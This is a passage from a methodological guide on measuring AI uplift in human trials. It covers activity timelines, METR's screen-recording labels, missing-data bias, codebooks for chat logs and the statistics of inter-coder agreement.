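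There is probably no correct threshold. The click-model paper notes the lack of a universal, workable definition of being on or off task. *Analysing Parallel and Passive Web Browsing Behavior* (2014) found that idling within browsing sessions is very common and that different ways of measuring it typically give different results. In an uplift trial, it is therefore sensible to report results under a shorter and a longer threshold as well as the registered one.

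An idle-time rule can bias the comparison even when it is the same in both arms. People with a chatbot wait for long replies and then read them, while people with a search engine click from page to page. Dropping every gap in activity longer than two minutes could therefore remove a lot of real work from the AI arm and very little from the control arm.

### A worked example

The table shows an invented hour from a laboratory trial.

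| Minutes | Window in front | Keyboard and mouse | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Browser | Active | Searching and reading |
| 10–18 | Chat | Active | Typing questions, scrolling through replies |
| 18–30 | Chat | No input | At the bench, carrying out the AI's instructions |
| 30–48 | Browser | Active | Reading an equipment manual |
| 48–60 | Notebook | Active | Writing up results |

The idle threshold can halve a team's measure of AI use. In a 60-minute session where the chat window has focus for 20 minutes, chat accounts for 33% of the time if measured by window focus. A five-minute idle rule removes 12 minutes of chat without input, which leaves 8 minutes of chat in 48 active minutes, or 17%. A 15-minute rule would keep those 12 minutes, so the figure would stay at 33%.

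The video shows that neither figure measures reliance on AI. During the 12 minutes that the idle rule removed, the participant was following the AI's instructions. Counting those minutes would not solve the problem, because the focus log would look the same if the participant had taken a break. Time is also a poor measure of reliance because someone can read a decisive sentence in ten seconds or spend an hour on advice they end up ignoring.

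To avoid losing information, researchers can keep separate tracks for the active window, the input and the physical activity, and combine them only when a question requires it. A description such as "chat open, no input, at the bench" is clumsy but more accurate than "using AI" or "idle".

The last step is to compare a random sample of labelled intervals with the video and report how often they match. The sample should include idle intervals and draw on both arms. If 15 of 20 intervals labelled idle turn out to be bench work, the team needs a different idle rule or should stop treating computer activity as a measure of effort.

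### METR's screen recordings

The METR developer trial, in which tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, shows how much work it takes to build a timeline from video. METR asked the programmers to record their screens. Becker and colleagues report that labellers then went through 128 recordings by hand, totalling 143 hours, or 29% of all the time the programmers spent. For the analysis, the team dropped tasks where it found cheating, where the recording was broken for more than 10% of its length, or where the recording and the programmer's own time report differed by more than 20%. That left 74 recordings, totalling 84 hours.

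The labels fell into eight broad activities: writing code, testing and debugging, reading or searching for information, managing files and the working environment, prompting an AI, waiting for its output, reviewing that output, and idling or miscellaneous work. The team divided these into 27 finer categories. The labels had a resolution of about ten seconds. Labellers could mark the start or end of an interval a few seconds early or late, but were told to avoid errors of ten seconds or more.

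METR wanted labellers who could program and had used Cursor's AI features, so that they could understand the recordings. Labellers marked the start and end of each activity while watching, then went back to assign labels. When a programmer alternated between reading and writing code, the labeller chose "writing" if writing took up more than half of the interval, and recorded reading separately only if it lasted about 30 seconds or more. Labellers could enter "unknown" or propose a new label. For AI use, they also noted the purpose, the model and the interface.

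Some labels depended on what happened later. A suggestion counted as "taken" only if the programmer kept it, so a labeller who saw someone accept a block of code had to check whether they later deleted it. Tidying up accepted AI code had its own label, because the same keystrokes would otherwise have counted as ordinary coding, and a labeller could not have told the two apart from a focus log.

METR planned to check one in ten submissions against its own labels and offered a $250 bonus for accurate timing. Becker and colleagues do not report how often the labels agreed, so readers cannot judge how far to trust small differences between categories.

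With AI allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent time prompting, waiting and reviewing instead, and were idle for a somewhat larger share. Across the 44 usable recordings with AI allowed, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time and waiting about 4%. Tasks took longer with AI allowed, so a smaller share does not always mean fewer minutes. If a task grows from 100 to 119 minutes and coding falls from 40% to 34% of the total, the programmer still codes for about 40 minutes.

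### What the labels can explain about the slowdown

The slowdown is the time AI added minus the time it saved, so it can't be calculated from the time spent reviewing and waiting alone. Those two activities account for 13% of the total (9% and 4%). If tasks take 19% longer, the extra time makes up about 16% of the new total. These figures don't establish that reviewing and waiting caused most of the slowdown, because the labels cannot show how long the same programmer would have taken on the same task without AI.

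The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* summarises the finding as extra time with the AI wiping out the time it saved on coding, research and testing. This is fair as arithmetic, but it does not identify the cause. Reviewing might have been wasted effort, or it might have prevented mistakes that would have taken longer to fix later. Becker and colleagues are more careful, treating the reviewing time as one piece of evidence that unreliable AI output contributed to the slowdown and listing waiting among the factors with an unclear effect.

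One programmer said he went on Twitter while the AI was generating code. A labeller could reasonably call this waiting, unrelated activity or both, so the 4% of time labelled as waiting may understate how much time people lost to slow responses.

The choice of recordings is a larger problem. Labellers started with the shorter ones to finish as many as possible, but task length was part of what the trial measured. If AI made some tasks take longer, picking short recordings would over-represent the AI-allowed tasks that went well. Programmers also often left the recorder off when making small changes after a colleague's review. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that both factors may bias the estimates of how people spent their time.

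The recordings provide a check on the main result. On the tasks where the team could compare the two measures, the slowdown was 25% by length of recording and 24% by the programmers' own reports. The slowdown is therefore unlikely to have come from programmers over-reporting their time on AI tasks, though both measures could be wrong by a similar proportion in each condition.

### METR's later work

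Coding agents have made such timelines harder to build. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Many of the developers now used agents such as Claude Code, and some found it hard to report their time because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. A screen recording has the same problem, since it would show the unrelated work while the agent made progress in the background.

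In the new estimates, AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the original trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers who most value AI often refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but the trial does not give a good replacement for the 19% figure.

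In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) also tried to measure time savings from logs alone, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. Each window counted only once, even if the person was running several sessions. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI.

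The resulting savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. The estimates are uncertain partly because the time counted in the windows depends on when messages are sent. Six one-line messages spread evenly over an hour count as 60 minutes of work, but the same six sent in quick succession may count as only ten. Half an hour spent reading code without typing isn't counted, which makes the apparent saving too large. The transcripts can also contain messages that one agent wrote to another in the user's place, though METR spot-checked 100 apparently human messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes.

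The person with the largest savings also ran the most agents in parallel, averaging at least 2.3 main agents at a time. METR suggests that trials that make people finish one task before starting the next may underestimate what AI can do. A timeline therefore needs to record the person's time separately from each agent's running time, because adding them together could show someone working a 20-hour day.

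Asking people directly avoids this bookkeeping but brings back faulty self-assessment. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for the change in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in the earlier trial.

A fixed task solves some of the selection problems, because participants cannot choose what to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active human time to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot does not show how either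 model compares with no AI. A different rule for when the active-time clock stops could also change the 4.4-hour figure.

### Pauses, bursts and pastes

Keystroke logs allow much finer timing within a single writing episode. Writing researchers measure the gaps between keypresses and often call any gap over two seconds a pause. A burst is the text someone produces before they pause or go back to revise. Longer bursts usually indicate greater fluency, and people tend to produce longer ones in their first language than in a language they are still learning.

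Researchers also look at where pauses fall. Writers tend to pause longer before a sentence than before a word, and longer before a word than within one. This fits the idea that they plan larger pieces of text at larger boundaries. A pause within a word is more likely to reflect a spelling problem or a search for the right key.

These patterns are averages over many pauses and do not show what happened during any particular one. A participant who stops typing for 40 seconds at the end of a paragraph may be planning the next paragraph, rereading the last one, reading a chatbot's reply on the other half of the screen or answering the door. The keystroke log is identical in all four cases. A focus log may pick up the chatbot if the participant clicks on its window, and a camera would show an empty chair if they went to the door, but neither can distinguish planning from daydreaming.

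METR's labellers had instructions to distinguish "thinking", when someone seemed to be working out what to do next, from "paused", when someone seemed to have stepped away. A screen recording may show the same still image for both, and the labeller then has to guess from what came before and after.

A paste can add hundreds of characters in a single event, so software that treats it as typing will report impossibly fast typing. Analysts should count pastes separately and record their length and, where possible, their source. A large paste can be a sign of AI use, but people also paste their own sentences when they rearrange a draft.

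### Missing recordings

Missing recordings reduce precision in any trial. They also bias the comparison if the reason they are missing is related to what the team wants to measure, and this is especially easy to overlook when only one arm is affected. In the invented trial below, each arm has 100 sessions, half lasting one hour and half lasting three. The true average is therefore two hours in both arms, and AI has no effect on time.

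| Missing recordings | Average in AI arm | Average in control arm | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 hours | 2.00 hours | None |
| 20 in the AI arm, evenly split between short and long | 2.00 hours | 2.00 hours | None |
| 20 long sessions in the AI arm | 1.75 hours | 2.00 hours | 12.5% faster |
| 20 long sessions in the AI arm, 20 short ones in the control arm | 1.75 hours | 2.25 hours | 22% faster |

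The third row could easily occur in practice. Long sessions give recording software more time to crash, and people who leave an agent running may switch off the recorder while they wait. The last row has the same number of missing recordings in each arm but the largest bias, so equal rates do not rule out bias. In the METR trial, the counts suggest that the filters removed similar shares of the labelled recordings, about 41% with AI allowed and 44% without. That is mildly reassuring, but the lost recordings could still have differed between the arms.

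Researchers can test how much the missing data might matter by filling it in with extreme values. In the third row, the 80 recorded sessions in the AI arm total 140 hours. If no session could exceed four hours, the 20 missing ones add between 0 and 80 hours, so the average across all 100 sessions is between 1.4 and 2.2 hours. This range includes the control arm's average of 2.0 hours, so the apparent speed-up could be entirely due to missing recordings. Other records can narrow the range. For example, if a missing session has a chat log that runs for three hours, the session lasted at least that long.

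Becker and colleagues did something similar with 27 tasks that peers had not reviewed by the end of the study, so the time spent on later corrections was unknown. They assumed a full hour of corrections for the unreviewed tasks in one condition and none in the other, then reversed the assumption. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other, so the missing correction times alone could not have produced it.

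Unfinished tasks can distort a comparison in the same way. In the first METR trial, programmers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and the slowdown among those who completed everything was 21%, close to the overall figure. In the second trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If people abandon the tasks that would take longest without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is, and the trial underestimates how much AI helps. Tasks that developers held back before randomisation leave out work on which AI might have helped most, though they do not bias the comparison between the tasks in the trial.

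## Writing a coding scheme for chat logs and recordings

A timeline can show that a participant spent eight minutes in the chat, but not whether they asked for an answer, checked one or argued with a refusal. To count such behaviours, coders read the records and label parts of them with codes, following the rules in a codebook. Without written rules, two coders with slightly different ideas of "checking the AI's answer" will label the same log differently, and the results will depend on who read it.

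### Drafting, testing and freezing the codebook

Researchers can draft the first codes from the questions in the trial's plan. If one question is whether people in the AI arm acted on the chatbot's answers, the codebook needs a code for uptake. Writing codes before anyone reads the records makes trials easier to compare and leaves little room to fit the codes to the results. But these codes cover only behaviour that someone expected.

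A team can also read the records first and write codes for what it finds. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), two researchers independently labelled 100 Reddit posts about AI and mental health without a preset list, then merged their labels into a codebook. This method can pick up behaviour the plan didn't anticipate, but in an uplift trial the team should draw such codes from pilot records, not the main trial's logs, and add them to the codes drafted from the plan.

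The pilot also shows where codes overlap. For *Graphing the Everyday* (2026), two researchers wrote 27 codes for interview comments, each with a definition, inclusion and exclusion rules and an example. Their agreement was still poor at first, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They discussed every disagreement, clarified the rules and reached 0.71 on comments they had not coded before. Testing on new comments matters because coders who have just discussed a record will probably agree on it next time, even if the written rule has not improved.

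Someone who did not write the codebook should also test it, because its writers may share an understanding that they did not write down. One of the three people who tested the Reddit codebook was new to it.

The team then freezes the codebook by saving a dated version and applying it unchanged to every record in the trial. *TACT* (2026), a procedure for coding text with several language models, forbids its AI coders to add codes, so that the scheme does not drift. Human coders can also drift, for example by gradually accepting weaker evidence of "checking". If the team finds a serious gap after the freeze, it can still add a code, but it should then recode the earlier records from both arms and report the new code as exploratory.

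### A sample codebook

The codebook below is for an invented trial in which people plan how to bake sourdough bread in a kitchen at 16°C. The column of borderline examples is the most useful for coders, who rarely need help with clear examples.

| Code | Definition | Include | Exclude | Clear example | Borderline example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task request | Asks the AI for a complete answer to the task | The task pasted in without comment | Requests for one part of the answer | Asks the AI to write the plan | Asks for a "sample plan" for the same kitchen: include, because it would serve as the answer |
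| Narrower request | Asks the AI for a fact, a step or a piece of text | Requests to edit part of a draft | Questions about reasons | Asks how much salt to use | Asks for every step of the plan, one prompt at a time: include each prompt and note the pattern |
| Explanation request | Asks the AI how or why something works | Requests to explain an earlier reply | Requests for a fact alone | Asks why cold dough rises slowly | Asks how long the dough should rise and why: include, because reasons take priority over facts |
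| Check | Compares an AI answer with another source | Web pages, books, a different model | Asking the same model if it is sure | Looks up the AI's rising time | Opens a relevant page for five seconds: exclude, unless a later action shows that they read it |
| Uptake | Adds a specific detail from an AI answer to the draft | Reworded details | Details the participant had also seen elsewhere | Pastes the AI's schedule into the plan | Adds salt after the AI mentions it, though the task sheet listed salt: exclude |
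| Refusal | The AI declines all or part of a request | Partial answers that state a limit | Errors and poor answers | Declines to reproduce a cookbook chapter | Answers an easier question without comment: exclude, but make a note |
| Retry after refusal | Seeks the refused content again | Rewording, a new chat, another model | Requests for different content | Repeats the request and claims to own the book | Asks for a summary of the chapter: include, because the content is the same |
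| Change of approach | Replaces the main method with another | Switches after a failure or a doubt | Corrections within the same method | Drops a long cold rise and plans to heat the dough | Lengthens the cold rise by two hours: exclude |
| Possible shortcut | Uses something that exists only because of the trial | Marking sheets, other participants' answers | Ordinary recipes, however helpful | Opens the trial's marking sheet | Finds a forum post about a cold kitchen: exclude, because any baker could find it |

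A prompt can receive only one of the three request codes, so their shares add up to 100%. Coders must therefore choose when a prompt fits two of them, so the explanation code has a priority rule. The other six codes can occur together, which preserves more information but means their shares can add up to more than 100%.

Here is how a coder might label one short session.

| Minutes | What the records show | Codes |
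|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Pastes the task into the chat and receives a plan with a 12-hour rise | Whole-task request |
| 4–6 | Pastes the plan into the submission | Uptake |
| 6–9 | Asks why dough rises slowly in the cold and learns that yeast is less active | Explanation request |
| 9–14 | Searches for rising times and reads a baker's chart that also gives 12 hours | Check |
| 14–16 | Asks for a chapter of a well-known cookbook, which the AI declines to reproduce | Narrower request; refusal |
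| 16–18 | Asks for a summary of the chapter and receives one that recommends warm water | Narrower request; retry after refusal |
| 18–23 | Opens the trial's marking sheet, which awards a point for warm water, then adds warm water to the plan | Possible shortcut |

The exclusion rule prevents a coder from adding "uptake" in the last row. The AI had recommended warm water a few minutes earlier, but the participant had also seen that detail on the marking sheet. The rule will miss some real uptake, but it will do so consistently.

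The same row shows why coders should record what they observed separately from what they inferred. They observed that the participant opened the sheet and then edited the plan. The claim that the edit came from the sheet is an inference, and the claim that the participant would have missed the point without the sheet is a less certain one. If the coding scheme has separate fields for the observation, the inference and the coder's confidence, someone who doubts the inference can still use the observation.

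### Choosing the coding unit

The coding unit is the part of the record that gets one set of labels. In the sourdough session, the choice of unit changes how common refusals seem.

| Unit | What it covers in this session | Units with a refusal | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One prompt or one reply | 1 of 8 | The wording of requests, AI errors |
| Exchange | A prompt and its reply | 1 of 4 | Refusals and what prompted them |
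| Episode | Writing the plan, then improving it | 1 of 2 | Checking, changes of approach |
| Session | All 23 minutes | 1 of 1 | Whether something happened at all |
| Participant | All of the person's sessions | 1 of 1 | Comparing the arms |

All five are correct, but "refusals occurred in 12.5% of cases" and "refusals occurred in every case" would give readers opposite impressions. A behaviour has more chances to appear at least once in a larger unit, so people who work for longer will tend to collect more codes. Comparisons between the arms should normally use the participant as the unit, because the trial randomised participants. A hundred exchanges from one person are much weaker evidence than one exchange from each of a hundred people.

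Coders also need rules for where a unit begins and ends. *Vibe to Code* (2026), a study of designers working with AI, defined a unit as a prompt, the resulting output and the participant's spoken reaction to it. A new prompt started a new unit, unless it was an addition made within five seconds of the previous prompt. Coders can apply such a rule almost mechanically. *Rationale in Development Chat Messages* (2017) let coders highlight anything from one sentence to a whole message. This isolates the relevant words, but two coders who notice the same thing may highlight different stretches of text, which makes their labels harder to compare.

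Dividing a log into episodes takes the most judgement. In the sourdough session, one coder might treat the cookbook requests as a separate episode, while another might see the whole session as one attempt to write a plan. One person can divide the log first and have both coders label the same pieces, so that disagreement about episodes isn't mixed with disagreement about codes.

### Hiding the arm and the outcome from coders

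Coders who know whether a participant succeeded may judge the same vague prompt as shrewd or lazy depending on the outcome. Before coding starts, a colleague who won't be coding can replace participants' names with random numbers, keep the key linking the two, remove scores and mix records from the two arms. Coders who label uptake need to see participants' drafts, but not the graders' marks.

Hiding the arm is much harder, because the presence of a chat log reveals it. For behaviours that occur in both arms, such as changes of approach or visits to a marking sheet, coders can work from search histories and drafts without the chat, though a sudden block of polished text in a draft may still reveal AI use. In screen video, a blacked-out chat window also reveals the arm. Researchers can measure how well blinding worked by asking coders to guess the arm of each record. If the arms are equal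 in size, coders who guess right 90% of the time are effectively unblinded.

Participants' writing often reveals their condition, even though Zhang and colleagues describe the language models that coded it as "condition-blind". After each task, people in the AI arm answered questions about how they had used AI models, and controls about how they had managed without them. One control participant wrote that the models "would have been hugely helpful". Withholding the arm's label from a coder does little to hide the condition when the text contains a sentence like that. Blinding would have been more likely to work if the team had coded only answers to the questions that both arms received, after removing any mention of AI.

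### A codebook for a live hacking competition

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) coded real chats on a much larger scale. It studied a 24-hour university contest in which teams solved security puzzles to find hidden strings of text called flags. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. The logs come from 38 of them and contain 2,299 messages in 168 chats. These 38 used an assistant the researchers had built to connect to Claude models and store every conversation. The study had no control arm, so it can describe how people worked with AI but cannot measure uplift.

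The team took its first codes from its own survey questions, an existing classification of AI errors and a review of prompting techniques. A coder then read randomly chosen logs, adding codes until 50 user turns produced no new ones, and refined the definitions on 40 random logs. After the team froze the codebook, the coder applied 72 codes and subcodes a total of 9,312 times. The whole process took more than 170 hours.

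The coder labelled prompts and AI replies turn by turn, and broader patterns by episode, which the team defined as a single task the user was trying to complete. Most codes could occur together. To stop heavy users from dominating the results, Tang and colleagues calculated how common each behaviour was within each participant's records and reported the median.

Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In the logs, they most often delegated, typically by pasting in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Delegation had a prevalence of 38%, while refining solutions together, asking for confirmation and rejecting suggestions averaged 16%. A survey alone would have been misleading here, but the participants were predicting their behaviour, and people may describe what they have done more accurately than what they will do.

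The success rate depends heavily on how tasks with unknown results are counted. The coder marked 212 successes, 230 failures and 221 tasks that had clearly ended with an unknown result. The team excluded the unknown ones, which gives an overall success rate of 48%. The rate would be 32% if they were all failures and 65% if they were all successes. The same exclusion affects the comparison between users with high AI expertise, who had a success rate of 62%, and those with low expertise, who had 27%. Skilled users may be more likely to leave the chat as soon as they have what they need, which would put more of their successes in the unknown group. The gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference, but its size is uncertain.

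Tang and colleagues claim that weaker players went "answer shopping", submitting the same challenge repeatedly in the hope of a lucky reply, and compare this to playing a slot machine. They acknowledge that they observed the repeated requests but inferred the motive. The supporting figure is also unclear. The main text gives 13% as the success rate of these repeated requests, well below the 27% for novices, but the appendix defines the same measure as the share that occurred alongside a failure, which would reverse its meaning. The appendix description is most likely the wrong one, since the main text's argument makes sense only if 13% is a success rate.

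The word "message" is ambiguous. The coder graded the quality of 1,430 prompts, but if the 2,299 messages include prompts and replies in roughly equal numbers, there were only about 1,150 prompts to grade. Perhaps "message" means a prompt, or some prompts received more than one grade. The short codebook printed in the paper also gives the same definition for near misses that the user noticed and those the user did not notice. The full codebook, which the team published online with decision rules and examples, may resolve these problems.

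A single coder did all the coding because the material was so technical. That coder could not see earlier labels, the hypotheses or the participants' condition, and recoded 50 logs after a 21-day break. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that recoding tests whether the coder was consistent, not whether the labels were right. They also asked the person who wrote the challenges to review six of the participants' logs for technical correctness. An uplift trial could add a similar expert review, because a coder trained to spot delegation may not notice that the AI's advice was wrong.

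### The Scale and SecureBio coding scheme

The Scale and SecureBio study had logs of almost everything its participants asked the models, but Zhang and colleagues mainly coded what participants wrote about the work. Their scheme has 21 yes-or-no codes: seven on interaction with AI, five on research methods, four on planning and quality, and five on emotions such as confusion and gratitude. Seven numeric measures, including word count and the number of sources mentioned, describe the writing itself.

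This choice changes what the codes mean. The code for verifying AI output applies when a participant explicitly states that they checked an answer, so the reported 83.1% is the share who mentioned checking at least once, which may differ from the share who checked. The questions may also have shaped the replies. Participants with AI were asked whether they had used it to find facts, explain concepts or brainstorm, among other things, and the scheme has a code for each of those three.

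Every code in the codebook has a definition, examples to include and criteria for exclusion, which is more than many studies provide, though borderline examples would have improved it. The codebook separates major error corrections, which would materially change the outcome, from minor ones such as typos and units. But one of its examples of a minor correction is changing "ml" to "μL", which differ by a factor of a thousand. That correction is minor if the participant had only mistyped a note, but major if they would have measured out the wrong amount. The codebook has no rule for deciding between the two, although the paper suggests that major error correction may help explain why AI improved performance.

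The code "LLM refusal" appears in the results but not in the codebook. It applies to 24.7% of the AI arm and 22.1% of the controls, who were not supposed to use language models. These controls may have broken the rules, mentioned refusals they had met on other tasks, or used a phrase that the coding software misclassified as a refusal. Without a definition, readers cannot tell contamination from a coding error. The missing definition also affects how to interpret the 89.6% who gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. The other 10.4% received a separate code, "jailbreak difficulty". If "LLM refusal" means what its name suggests, more than twice as many participants met a refusal as reported difficulty with safeguards.

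It is also unclear what these percentages count. The table's caption gives 57 participants and describes the figures as proportions of participants who received each code at least once. But one of the control figures is 98.5%, which is only possible with a group of at least 65. All the figures for the AI arm fit a denominator of 77, and all those for the control arm fit 68, which makes 145 units in total. The study had only 67 combinations of person and condition, even counting the ten people who worked in both conditions twice.

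The units may be combinations of a participant, a condition and a benchmark. The ten people without technical backgrounds worked on up to six benchmarks in each condition, so a total of 145 would be plausible. In that case, the 89.6% is 69 of 77 combinations. If about half of the 47 technical participants had AI and each of them counts once, the ten people without technical backgrounds account for more than 50 of the 77. The eight combinations with reported difficulty might come from eight people or from as few as two. A researcher needs to distinguish between those cases before claiming how many people struggled with safeguards.

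The unit also matters for the study's explanation of its main result. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI access raised the share of responses with a major error correction by 37.2 percentage points, with an interval from 5.6 to 66.5. In the table of participants, only 16.9% of the AI arm and 10.3% of the controls received that code. The estimate comes from a statistical model of individual responses, while the table counts participants, and the team warns against using those counts to compare the arms. Still, a rise of 37 points is hard to reconcile with the table when about five-sixths of the AI arm never received the code, unless a few participants wrote a large share of the responses or the model's estimate is badly off. Publishing the number of people, units and responses behind each percentage would let readers see which explanation is right.

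## Measuring agreement between coders, human and automated

Two people can apply the same written rule and still produce different labels. To find out how often this happens, researchers have two or more coders independently label the same subset of records, then compare the labels. Low agreement means the rule is unclear or at least one coder is often wrong. Either way, the difference between the arms may depend on who did the coding. High agreement is less conclusive, because coders with the same training can make the same mistakes.

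### Five measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the simplest measure, but coders can agree by chance. Two coders who each tossed a coin for every episode would agree on about half of them. Kappa, alpha and AC1 all correct for chance agreement, in different ways. In the table, A is the share of units on which the coders agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance.

| Measure | Formula | Data it suits |
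|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A | Any set of categories, as a first check |
| Cohen's kappa | (A − E) ÷ (1 − E), where E assumes that each coder assigns labels at random, at their own usual rates | Two coders, unordered categories, no missing labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels together) | Any number of coders; categories, ranks or numbers; missing labels allowed |
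| Gwet's AC1 | (A − E) ÷ (1 − E), where E = 2p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no code and p is the average share of "yes" labels | Two or more coders, unordered categories |
| Intraclass correlation | Variance between units ÷ (variance between units + variance between coders + remaining variance) | Numbers, such as minutes or ratings out of ten |

The intraclass correlation has several versions, which can give different values for the same data. Suppose two coders estimate how many minutes each participant spent checking the AI's answers. The variance is 80 between sessions, 5 between coders (one of them tends to give higher figures) and 15 for everything else. The formula in the table gives 80 ÷ 100, or 0.80. A version that ignores constant differences between coders gives 80 ÷ 95, or 0.84, which is fine if only the ranking of sessions matters. A version for the average of the two coders' estimates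 gives 80 ÷ 90, or 0.89. A paper that reports 0.89 without naming the version could therefore have the same level of agreement between coders as one that reports 0.80.

### A rare code

The measures disagree most when a code is rare, as shortcuts usually are. Two coders label 200 episodes in an invented trial.

| | Coder B: shortcut | Coder B: no shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: shortcut | 6 | 5 | 11 |
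| Coder A: no shortcut | 5 | 184 | 189 |
| Total | 11 | 189 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 190 of the 200 episodes, or 95%. Each coder uses the shortcut label 5.5% of the time, so two people who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree on 0.055² + 0.945², or 89.6%, of the episodes. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.950 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896), or 0.52.

Alpha compares the coders' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The coders disagree on 5% of the episodes. Pairing all 400 labels (22 for a shortcut and 378 against) at random would produce disagreement in 10.4% of pairs. Alpha is 1 − 5 ÷ 10.4, which is also 0.52.

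AC1 uses a far lower figure for chance agreement, 2 × 0.055 × 0.945, or 10.4%. The result is (0.950 − 0.104) ÷ (1 − 0.104), or 0.94.

Unlike these figures, positive agreement directly measures how well the coders agree about shortcuts. Between them, the coders applied the shortcut label 22 times, and 12 of those labels had a match from the other coder, which gives 55%. The equivalent figure for episodes without a shortcut is 97%. The 95% overall agreement therefore comes almost entirely from episodes in which neither coder found a shortcut.

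### Which measure to trust

Researchers disagree about kappa and AC1 because they disagree about how chance agreement arises. Kappa is calculated as if any label could have been a guess. Since random guesses of "no shortcut" would nearly always match, agreement on those episodes counts for little. AC1 is based on the assumption that coders guess only on difficult episodes, and that few episodes were difficult if nearly all of them received the same label.

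Critics of kappa object that it gives coders lower scores when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two coders each catch 90% of real shortcuts and correctly leave 95% of other episodes unmarked, and their errors are independent. If half of all episodes contain a shortcut, their kappa is 0.72. If only 5% do, it falls to 0.41, although the coders are just as skilled, while AC1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

AC1 has a worse problem in this setting. If someone who never marks a shortcut replaced coder B, percent agreement would fall only from 95% to 94.5%, and AC1 would still be 0.94. Kappa and positive agreement would both fall to zero, as they should if the purpose of the coding is to find shortcuts.

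For rare codes, a team should publish the four counts, positive agreement, and kappa or alpha. Positive agreement isn't corrected for chance, but it hardly needs to be here, since random labels at these rates would produce a positive agreement of only 5.5%. Readers can calculate any other agreement measure from the four counts.

Fixed cut-offs for agreement are conventions. On a common scale, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is moderate and one between 0.61 and 0.80 is substantial, while many content analysts want an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Agreement between the two equally skilled coders above would count as substantial or barely moderate depending on how often participants took shortcuts. The agreement a trial needs also depends on the claim. A kappa of 0.6 may be enough to show that most participants used the chatbot, but not to show that shortcuts were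 twice as common in one arm as in the other.

Small samples make cut-offs even less meaningful. In the rare-code example, a 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.26 to 0.78, even if all 200 episodes are independent. If the coders had agreed on two more shortcuts, without changing how many each coder labelled, kappa would have been 0.71, and if they had agreed on two fewer, it would have been 0.33.

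### Agreement on where episodes begin and end

All these calculations assume that the coders label the same pieces of the record. If they also decide where episodes begin and end, they can agree on every label and still produce different counts. Suppose both label a half-hour stretch "searching", but the first counts it as one episode and the second as three. Their labels match for every minute, but the second coder reports three times as many searches.

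To measure agreement on episode boundaries, researchers set a tolerance and count matches. If one coder starts new episodes at minutes 10, 25 and 40, and the other at 10, 27 and 50, a two-minute tolerance gives two matches out of three, or 67%. With no tolerance, agreement falls to 33%, so the registered plan should state the tolerance. For a behaviour that takes up part of a session, overlap is more useful. If one coder marks a shortcut from minute 10 to 20 and the other from 14 to 24, they share 6 of the 14 minutes that either marked, or 43%.

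Agreement on where episodes begin and end also needs checking in each arm. Coders may split the AI arm's sessions more finely because each new prompt is a natural place to divide a chat log, while a search history has fewer obvious breaks. This would create a difference in episode counts unrelated to how people worked. Having one person divide all the records avoids disagreement between coders but doesn't prevent this bias.

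### The double-coding procedure

Coders train on pilot records until they agree well on records they have not yet discussed. The pilot records should not count towards the reported agreement.

Two coders then independently label a sample from the main trial. A simple random sample is inefficient for rare codes, since 100 episodes might contain only five shortcuts. The team can add episodes that are likely to contain a shortcut, such as those in which a participant visited a page containing the task's text. Coders should not know which episodes the team added, because they would look harder at those.

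Enriching the sample in this way raises kappa, as the example of the two equally skilled coders shows. To estimate agreement across the whole trial, the team has to record how it chose each episode and then weight the results accordingly. If it took every flagged episode and one in ten of the rest, each unflagged episode in the sample should count ten times.

Flags also tend to find the obvious cases. Coders may do well on shortcuts that left a trace in the browser history but badly on others, so the sample also needs plenty of unflagged episodes. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) deals with a related problem in ASPIRE, a trial that randomised groups of people. Clinicians' reports of the outcome could be wrong, but the parents' reports available for checking them came from a non-random subset, so relying on the parents'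 reports alone could introduce selection bias.

Confidence intervals for agreement, like comparisons between the arms, should use the participant as the unit of analysis. The usual method is a cluster bootstrap. The team draws participants at random with replacement, keeps all the episodes of each person drawn, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this several thousand times. The 95% interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

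After the team calculates agreement, the coders or a third person settle the differences, a step called adjudication. The third person should not know who gave which label, or they will tend to favor the more senior coder. Agreement after adjudication is 100% by design, so only the earlier figure is evidence of reliability.

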